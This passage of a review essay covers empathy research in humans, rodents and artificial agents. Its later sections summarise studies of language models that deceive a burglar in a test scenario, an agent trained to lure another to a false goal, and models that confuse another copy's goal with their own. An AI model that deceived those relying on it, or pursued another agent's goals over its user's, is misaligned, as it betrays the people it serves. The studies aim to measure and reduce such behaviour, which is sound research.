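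Experiments of this kind have found people who fit each row. Someone who helps when it is easy to leave might only want to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, so helping doesn't prove concern. But the design rules out the simplest selfish explanation, that the volunteer only wants to stop seeing the suffering.

### What do rats do about another rat's pain?

The strongest evidence that animals share pain in the brain comes from rats. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from a brain area that is active in people both when they are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Of the 84 cells they could follow throughout the experiment, 59 responded more when the rat saw another rat get a shock than when a shock hurt nobody.

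Of those 59 cells, 28 also responded when a hot laser hurt the observing rat itself, and 14 responded to a tone that the rat had learned to fear. Only three responded to both, so most of the cells were not simply responding to anything unpleasant. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the cells' activity could also estimate the strength of the observer's own pain. Carrillo and colleagues caution that differences in arousal might explain why cells responded to pain and not to the tone.

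When researchers temporarily switched off this area with a drug, rats froze less while watching another rat get shocks, but they still froze as much as usual when they heard the frightening tone. So the area seems to help cause the contagion. But the experiment measured freezing, not helping, so it cannot show whether shared pain leads to care.

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave rats something they could do about it. A rat could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once the researchers knew which lever it preferred, they wired that lever to shock a rat in the next compartment. They then measured how far the first rat changed its behaviour:

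switching = (B − S) / (B + S)

Here B is the share of presses on the preferred lever before the shocks began, and S is the share afterwards. A rat that goes from 80% to 40% scores 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33, and one that stops pressing that lever scores 1.

The researchers also varied the conditions, and counted the rats whose change was too large to put down to chance:

| Condition | Rats that switched |
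|---|---|
| The preferred lever shocks the neighbour | 9 of 24 |
| Nobody gets shocks | 1 of 14 |
| The neighbour gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 0 of 8 |
| The preferred lever shocks the neighbour, but the rat has never had a shock itself | 2 of 14 |
| The neighbour is a stranger | 2 of 12 |
| The harmful lever gives two pellets and the other gives one | 3 of 7 |
| The harmful lever gives three pellets and the other gives one | 0 of 11 |

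Most of the rats did not switch levers, and none did when it meant giving up two pellets out of three. Those that switched were responding to the effect of their own action, since rats whose neighbours got the same shocks regardless of their choices did not switch. Rats also switched less when the researchers deactivated the anterior cingulate cortex, which connects harm avoidance to the area that Carrillo and colleagues studied.

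Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues say that their results do not show altruism. A rat that has been shocked may find another's squeals unpleasant, or take them as a sign of danger, and avoid the lever for its own benefit. Rats will also change levers to avoid loud noises and bright lights. And because the rat could not leave, the experiment matched only the condition in Batson's design where leaving is hard, and there selfish and altruistic motives predict the same behaviour.

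A third lever that closed a soundproof door between the compartments would give the rat an easy escape from its neighbour's distress. A rat that only wanted relief could close the door and go back to its favourite lever, while one that cared about its neighbour would keep avoiding that lever. The test only works if the rat understands that the shocks continue behind the door, and rats may not.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later test by Hess and colleagues, in which rats could either get food and shock a neighbour, or get no food and deliver no shock. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes. Charron and colleagues want more replications before researchers rely on the task.

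Another task involved no pain. A rat chose between a compartment where only it got food and one where a partner got food too. It chose food for both more often when the partner was a real rat than when it was a toy. Relief from shared distress can't easily explain this, though the rat may have liked eating in company.

### Mirrored aggression

Mirroring can also involve hostile states. *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes how Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues recorded from cells in the hypothalamus, an evolutionarily old structure deep in the brain. They found that nearly the same set of cells was active when a male mouse fought and when it watched two others fight. The cells responded even when the watching mouse had never fought or seen a fight before, but not when mice watched others sniff, groom or run on a wheel.

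These cells also help produce aggression. When the researchers inhibited them, mice attacked and threatened an intruder a third as often. When the researchers activated them, mice attacked male intruders about three times as often as usual, and also attacked females and threatened their own reflections.

The researchers did not test whether watching a fight made the observers more aggressive. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* reports that mice do become more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse attack, but through cells in a different brain area. The original finding was based on a small sample of cells, but *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* found shared activity for watching and attacking among a wider group of cells in the region originally studied.

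Some scientists doubt that these cells should be called "mirror neurons". An outside researcher quoted by Bodemeier Loayza Careaga, in *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, regards mirroring as a cognitive ability, but most evidence links this part of the hypothalamus to producing behaviour. Whatever we call them, the cells show that a brain system that promotes attack can use a shared code for self and other.

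This shows that the effect of mirroring depends on which state an observer shares, and with whom, though shared pain could still lead to care. A mouse watching a fight could share the attacker's rage or the victim's fear, and mirroring alone does not determine which.

### When do infants begin to feel concern?

Hoffman thought that young infants confuse others' distress with their own, so he expected contagion to grow into concern only after they could tell self from other. Doris Bischof-Köhler linked concern more specifically to a concept of self, which would delay concern until the second year.

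*Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013) rejects three assumptions behind this view: that young infants cannot tell self from other, that they cannot feel concern, and that they become upset because they mistake others' distress for their own. It argues that infants can be concerned about someone without being able to reflect on themselves. Newborns also react differently to their own cry and another infant's, which counts against the claim that they generally confuse self and other. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) reports that infants rarely became upset themselves when they saw someone else in distress, though they should have done so often if they mistook the distress for their own.

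Davidov and colleagues tested 165 infants at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. They looked for a serious or worried expression, and for gestures and sympathetic sounds directed at a person in distress, and found signs of concern from three months. Their paper, *Caring babies*, also reports that infants who showed more concern early on later did more to help people in distress. This is some evidence that the early expressions reflected concern, but the infants who showed more of it may just have been more sociable at both ages.

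A baby who stares gravely at a crying woman may be concerned or may just be paying attention. To help distinguish the two, *When do children begin to care for others?* tested 127 infants at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, both while the infant's mother or an experimenter pretended to be in pain and while the experimenter laughed. The infants' responses to the two emotions differed only slightly and inconsistently in the first year, but clearly in the second. At six months, infants who scored higher on concern also tended to be more distressed, which suggests emotional contagion.

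This comparison makes the evidence for concern at three months less convincing, because a score for concern should be much lower when the other person is laughing. But it doesn't show that younger infants are indifferent. Neuroscience News' *Babies display empathy for victims as early as 6 months* describes an experiment in which infants aged five to nine months saw one figure become distressed after another bullied it. More than 80% then chose the distressed figure over one that had not been upset, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They showed no preference when they saw the same emotions without a cause. The infants therefore took the context into account, but they may have chosen the figure without caring about it.

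*Infrared imaging uncovers emotional sensitivity in 10-month-old babies* (Setionago, 2025) reports that infants in more than one culture had measurable emotional responses to other infants' distress. A bodily response of this kind could come from either contagion or concern.

*Predicting autism from young infants' empathic responding* offers better evidence of concern for others in infancy. The researchers tested infants at 6, 9 and 12 months and recorded which were later diagnosed with autism. Those infants had responded less than the others to a person pretending to be in distress, but not to a video of a crying baby or to other people's happiness. Generally dulled emotion would have reduced all three responses. A response specific to a distressed person in the room therefore seems to develop in the first year, though it could be interest in the person rather than concern.

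The evidence that children feel concern for others is good from the second year and suggestive before that. The timing in the second year fits the idea that concern needs a concept of self, but children at that age are also learning to talk, walk over to people and offer comfort, which could also explain the timing. If Davidov and colleagues are right about the first year, children don't have to outgrow a period of contagion before they can feel concern.

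### What decides between compassion and schadenfreude?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might produce social instincts, argues that a shared feeling cannot by itself determine how someone responds to it. People learn to cringe when they are about to be punched. The brain's representation of someone else being punched partly overlaps with its representation of being punched, so watching it happen produces a weaker version of the signal to cringe. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", which he stresses is fast and involuntary.

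The same brief signal can lead to opposite reactions. It hurts to see a friend humiliated, but it can be enjoyable to see a rival humiliated. When someone is furious, the other person's calm can make things worse. Byrnes therefore proposes that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine the signal with other information, such as the observer's own state and how much the observer likes the person. A very simple circuit of this kind might calculate

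reward = L × F

where L is liking and F is the other person's feeling, both on a scale from −1 to 1. If a friend is in pain, L might be 0.5 and F −0.6, which gives −0.3, so the sight is unpleasant. If L is −0.5 for a rival, the same pain gives +0.3. Both observers have simulated the feeling equally well, and both know whose it is.

Byrnes treats ordinary empathy as a longer and stronger simulation, in which the observer's feelings come to match the other person's. Byrnes thinks this always favours helping, because the observer wants the shared pain to stop, but also notes that people sometimes shut a sufferer out. An observer who shares someone's pain may therefore either help or leave.

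The best reply to Byrnes is that learning could explain what he attributes to inborn circuits. A child may come to dislike a brother's crying if it usually means trouble for both of them, and to enjoy a rival's disappointment if it usually means a bigger slice of cake. The rat results fit this explanation quite well, since rats that had never been shocked showed no clear tendency to spare their neighbours. A rat that has been hurt can learn to associate squeals with pain without any special circuit for sympathy.

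This reply challenges the claim that the circuits are inborn, but not Byrnes's more basic point that something besides the shared representation has to make another's pain unpleasant or pleasant. If that something is only learning about one's own rewards, the result isn't concern, because we would expect the child to stop minding the brother's crying once it no longer predicts trouble for the child.

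Learning also poses a problem for Byrnes's account. Each time a man watches someone else get punched, he isn't hit himself, so he should gradually learn not to cringe. Learning could similarly weaken the arm-waving robot's leftover links to its partner's gestures. Byrnes suggests that the inborn circuits detect when a simulated feeling concerns another person and withhold the correction that would teach the man not to cringe. On this view, telling self from other would help preserve the shared feeling.

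The rat experiments offer a hint of fading but don't test it clearly. In the recordings by Carrillo and colleagues, the cingulate response to another rat's shocks was weaker in the last five trials than in the first five, while the response to the rat's own pain did not weaken. In the lever experiment, rats that switched mostly did so on the first day and kept to their choice for the next two. But these rats had little chance to learn that the neighbour's squeals no longer meant danger to themselves, because they avoided the harmful lever and the researchers made them press it only twice a day. If rats had to hear the squeals many more times without ever getting a shock, a learned fear should fade, and any remaining reluctance to press the lever would be harder to explain without something like Byrnes's circuits.

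## What do artificial agents do when self and other share a representation?

Programmers decide what a simulated agent finds rewarding, whereas researchers who study rats have to work it out. Programmers can give two agents the same information about a partner but let the partner's condition affect only one agent's reward. This separates knowing another's state from having a reward that depends on it, which is hard to do in animals.

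### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based their first simulation on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

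The further the Possessor's energy is from its ideal level, the larger its drive, D. Its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = β × (D(now) − D(next))

β sets the scale. In this simulation, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first had no information about the Partner's energy and no stake in it. The second could observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not observe it, but had half of the Partner's drive added to its own, which they call affective empathy:

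D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth had both.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high, the Partner's is low and β is 1. Without the coupling, passing food brings no reward and leads to an average loss of about 0.29, because the Possessor has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy, which eating would have prevented. With the coupling, the Partner's recovery lowers the Possessor's drive by 1.47, so passing food brings a net reward of about 1.18. Observing the Partner's energy doesn't change either value.

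Without the coupling, the trained agents rarely passed food, even when they could observe the Partner's energy. With it, they kept both themselves and the Partner going. Coupled agents that could not observe the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could observe it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

In this first simulation, observation alone was almost certain to fail, because a selfish Possessor never gains by passing food. A later simulation was a fairer test because each agent had a selfish reason to keep the other alive. Both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Agents without the coupling still did not learn to help. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning rule discounted future rewards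 by 1% per step, so a meal 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of a meal now. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards might have learned to help, since the agent they helped could later help them.

In these experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man then made the Possessor infer it from the Partner's "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produces from an agent's energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, and applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression. It therefore learned a self-other mapping from its own body, much as some robots learned theirs by watching their own arms. The mapping works because the researchers gave both agents the same expression network.

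They tested this on a row of five positions, where the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived:

| How the Possessor used the Partner's expression | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| As information only (two versions) | 342 and 356 | 295 and 368 |
| Coupled to its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
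| Both (two versions) | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An agent used 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ended if its energy fell below −1, so a Partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. The Possessors that used the expression only as information did about as well as if they had never fed the Partner.

Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to work as well as it did, and they call for more experiments. Perhaps a random decoder's output still varies with the Partner's energy, so an agent trying to keep the output near zero sometimes has to feed the Partner. Results with untrained decoders varied widely between runs.

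### Rescue as pain relief

Yoshida and Man defined the coupling between agents with a formula in the drive. Feng, Zeng and Lu had a network learn part of the connection between one agent's pain and another's (*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, 2022).

The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its steering is damaged, and a command to go right takes it left. The program treats the resulting prediction error as a sign of damage and activates a group of "pain" neurons. These activate motor neurons that turn the agent red, the equivalent of a cry or a grimace.

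The agent can see its own colour, and it learns to link the sight of red with the command to turn red. The learning rule is a form of Hebbian learning that depends on the order in which neurons fire. If a visual neuron fires t milliseconds before a motor neuron, the link from the first to the second grows by

0.25 × e^(−t/10)

A lead of 5 milliseconds adds about 0.15. If the visual neuron fires second, the link weakens slightly.

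The agent sees red about 200 milliseconds after the command to turn red, but its motor neurons are still firing when the sight arrives. The visual neurons therefore fire just before the next motor signals, which strengthens the link from the visual neurons to the motor neurons. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red activates the motor neurons for turning red, which activate the pain neurons through connections the researchers set in advance.

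With learning, the sight of red also comes to inhibit a separate group of motor neurons, which Feng and colleagues call anti-mirror neurons. These neurons are therefore active only when the agent itself turns red. Their inhibition keeps an observer from turning red in sympathy and indicates that the pain belongs to another agent.

In the rescue experiment, this trained agent started in a safe zone and a second agent started in a danger zone with no exit. The second agent hit the dangerous object and turned red, which activated the first agent's pain neurons. The first agent moved around until it happened to touch a switch that opened a passage. The second agent left at once, recovered and turned green, and the first agent's pain neurons stopped firing. The program treats this relief as a reward, so the first agent learned to take the shortest route to the switch.

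Feng and colleagues regard the relief as an intrinsic motive for altruism. However, their agent could get it only by rescuing the other agent, like a volunteer in Batson's design who has to stay and watch. A second switch that lowered a screen between the two agents would also have ended the first agent's pain, and the learning rule would have rewarded it for using that switch. The network also responds to a colour, so a red wall would activate the pain neurons even with no agent to rescue.

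The experiment is a demonstration and does not include a comparison agent without the learned links. The result of such a comparison is easy to predict, because that agent would have had no pain to relieve and so no reward to learn from. The model's contribution is to explain how an agent could learn to link another's display of pain to its own pain, provided that both agents display pain in the same way.

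### Do mirror-like units make a network cooperative?

A shared code for self and other can appear without anyone designing it. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on a game called Frog and Toad and looked for units that responded both when Frog was in trouble and when Toad was. In the game, two players cross a strip of ground. Rough ground drains their energy, a player with none left is stuck, and the screen moves on only if both players do. A player can hop, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap five spaces, or help by giving up one unit of energy so that the other gains two.

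The networks learned from labelled examples instead of playing. Wyrick generated about six million positions by random play, wrote a function that labels each with roughly the best action for Frog, and trained the networks to reproduce the labels. To measure mirroring, Wyrick compared each unit's average activity when neither player was stuck, when only Frog was, and when only Toad was:

score = the smaller of (Frog stuck − neither stuck) and (Toad stuck − neither stuck)

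The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score over all units. In one network, which chose the labelled action 92.1% of the time, one unit's activity rose from 0.005 to 0.048 when Frog was stuck and to 0.040 when Toad was stuck, so it scores about 0.035. Another unit's activity rose from 0.020 to 0.074 for Toad but fell to 0.013 for Frog, so its score is slightly negative.

Four of the 17 units in this network's first layer responded clearly to both players. Wyrick sees them as a basis for something like empathy. A simpler explanation is that they respond to the number 9, which the game's code uses to mark any stuck player, whereas a hopping Frog is a 4 and a hopping Toad is a 5. A unit that responds to 9s would get a high score without representing anything about self and other. Mirroring peaked early in training and then declined as the networks became more accurate, which makes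 it doubtful that skilled play depends on it.

Wyrick traced the signals and found that the four mirror-like units fed mainly into a unit that triggers leaping, which Wyrick calls self-preservation. One route to helping used only units that respond specifically to Toad's trouble. Another route used those units and three of the mirror-like ones, and Wyrick interprets this route as affective empathy.

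Even on this second route, most of the signal seems to come from units that respond differently to each player. Multiplying each unit's average activity when Toad is stuck by the strength of its connection gives about 0.009 for the two Toad-specific units and 0.003 for the three mirror-like ones. This estimate is rough because it ignores the other inputs. Wyrick does not report switching off the mirror-like units, which would show whether helping depends on them.

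The network learns to help because its training labels include "help" wherever that was the best action for Frog according to Wyrick's function. Helping can be best for Frog because a stuck Toad stops Frog from advancing. The training could produce a network that helps at the right moments even if none of its units responded to both players.

### Making a language model represent itself and others alike

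A more direct approach is to train a model until it represents itself and others similarly. *Self-Other Overlap*, a post by researchers at the company AE Studio, introduced this kind of training, inspired by evidence linking self-other overlap in the human brain to helpfulness. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training would make language models less deceptive in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

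They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a list of numbers, or activations, at a chosen layer of the model. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two lists:

loss = ((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n

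If the lists were (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the loss would be (0.04 + 0 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.13. The loss has no term for honesty or Bob's welfare.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive one is, and the researchers count it as deception if the model recommends the other room. They trained each model five times from different random starts and tested each version on 250 examples:

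| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a drop in Mistral's deception rate from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up. The larger models also stopped deceiving altogether in a treasure-hunt story that was not part of their training, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases. Scores on a general ability test hardly changed for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the larger models.

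The training probably works because a model has no reason to name the wrong room when advising itself. If it processes advice to Bob in the same way, it names the right room for him too. However, the honest answer in the burglar test is always the room with the expensive object, so a model that had only learned to favour valuable objects would score just as well. Having Bob look for the cheap object instead would distinguish between these explanations.

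The test does not measure concern either. Telling a burglar where the valuables are is honest, but it does nothing for their owner.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents, and the result shows how overlap can improve behaviour without creating any interest in the other agent. A blue agent can tell which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that can't tell follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark. They then kept this reward but also trained the blue agent to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was nearby. A second term in the loss discouraged large changes in the blue agent's movements. The blue agent ended up behaving much like one that had never been rewarded for deception.

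Here, "self" meant the red agent was out of range, and "other" meant the program had edited it into view. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to ignore the red one, so it heads straight for the goal, and the red agent benefits by following. If the red agent had been stuck and needed fetching, the same training would presumably have made the blue agent less likely to notice.

### The agent must still know whose goal is whose

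The main objection to overlap training is that an agent has to tell itself apart from others to serve them. If a woman asks an assistant for a sandwich, it should bring her one, not make one for itself. An assistant that negotiates a tenant's rent should withhold the most the tenant would pay from the landlord, but not from the tenant. Deceiving someone and keeping the tenant's secret both depend on tracking who wants what, so training that removes the ability to deceive could also damage the ability to keep secrets.

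Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they aim to increase overlap while preserving the distinctions a model needs. To check this, they gave models a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thinks it is. After training, Mistral and Gemma were still right every time, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time, so the models could still distinguish Bob's belief from their own. But this doesn't test whether they can distinguish what people want, which is the objection's main concern. A closer test would give the model and a user different goals and check whose goal the model pursues.

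In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) ran a similar test on language models that share information through a cache, which stores the results of processing a text. Xu told one copy of a model to choose a delivery service by speed and a second copy to choose by reliability, then let the second copy read the first one's cache alongside its own. Only the first copy's instructions mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries.

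The second copy gave the correct surcharge every time, so it had received the information. But when asked which priority it had been given at the start, it named the other copy's priority in 49.3% of answers for Qwen3-4B and 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did this without the link. Labelling the priority with its owner's name made little difference. When the first copy sent a signed text message instead, the second never mistook the priority for its own.

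Placing the borrowed cache before the model's own, instead of at the same positions, reduced the error to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. In Qwen, the change weakened the borrowed priority's influence but did not help the model attribute that priority to the other copy. When asked for the other copy's priority, Qwen was right in 12.8% of answers, down from 17.3%.

Xu did not train any model for overlap, and measured the models' reports rather than their actions. The experiment still shows that a model can use another's information perfectly while losing track of whose goal came with it. This resembles goal alignment and, as in the helping robots, is not benevolent. The second copy did not adopt the other's priority for the other's sake, and adopting it would leave its own user worse off.

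Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, criticise overlap training as "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside a model. They propose that an agent should instead use its own decision-making to recognise other agents and work out their goals. Their program uses a network trained to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. It then observes two dots, one heading for a corner and the other moving at random. For each step, it predicts what would happen if an agent somewhat like itself were choosing the actions, and adjusts the assumed values until its predictions fit the dots' movements.

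After 35 rounds, the program could imitate the purposeful dot almost as well as the agent that had controlled it, despite the distraction of the random one. So far it only infers what another agent is trying to do. Kuhn and colleagues plan to combine the other's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with the program's own:

joint policy = f(own policy, other's policy)

How the agent treats others depends entirely on f, which is not yet specified. One choice of f would give both policies equal weight, another would make the agent ignore the other agent, and a third would make it use its knowledge of the other agent to hinder that agent.

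### When does sharing lead to help?

| Agent | What it shares | What training rewards | Where the motive to help enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, observation only | Information about the Partner's energy | A fall in its own drive | Nowhere |
| Yoshida and Man, coupled | Bodily state | A fall in the combined drive | The weight of 0.5 on the Partner's drive |
| Feng and colleagues | Pain activity | Relief from that activity | The rule that relief is rewarding |
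| Wyrick | Activations for a stuck player | Matching the labelled action | Labels that include helping |
| Carauleanu and colleagues, language models | Activations for paired prompts | Similar activations | The advice the model would give itself |
| Carauleanu and colleagues, blue agent | Activations with and without the red agent | Luring the red agent, and similar activations | Nowhere: it mostly ignores the red agent |
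| Kuhn and colleagues | A way of making decisions | Accurate prediction | The unspecified rule f |

A shared representation did not produce help by itself in any of these agents. The agents that helped did so because the shared quantity already affected their reward, or because they were trained on examples of helping. Yoshida and Man's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the agents with and without the coupling could have the same information about the Partner.

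Their formula also shows that sharing a representation doesn't determine whether the Possessor finds it rewarding to feed the Partner. If the weight on the Partner's drive were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the Possessor could read the Partner's expression just as accurately, but feeding a hungry Partner in the earlier example would lower the Possessor's reward by 1.47 instead of raising it by that much. This fits Byrnes's argument that something besides the shared feeling determines whether another's pain is unpleasant or welcome.

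A positive weight may not amount to other-directed motivation, depending on what it applies to. When the simulator put the Partner's true energy into the Possessor's drive, only a change in the Partner's actual condition could lower that part of the drive. When the Possessor had to infer the energy from an expression, a Partner that merely looked well fed would have lowered the drive just as much. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding an action that changes the Partner's expression without feeding it, making that action easier than fetching food, and seeing which of the two the agent learns to use.
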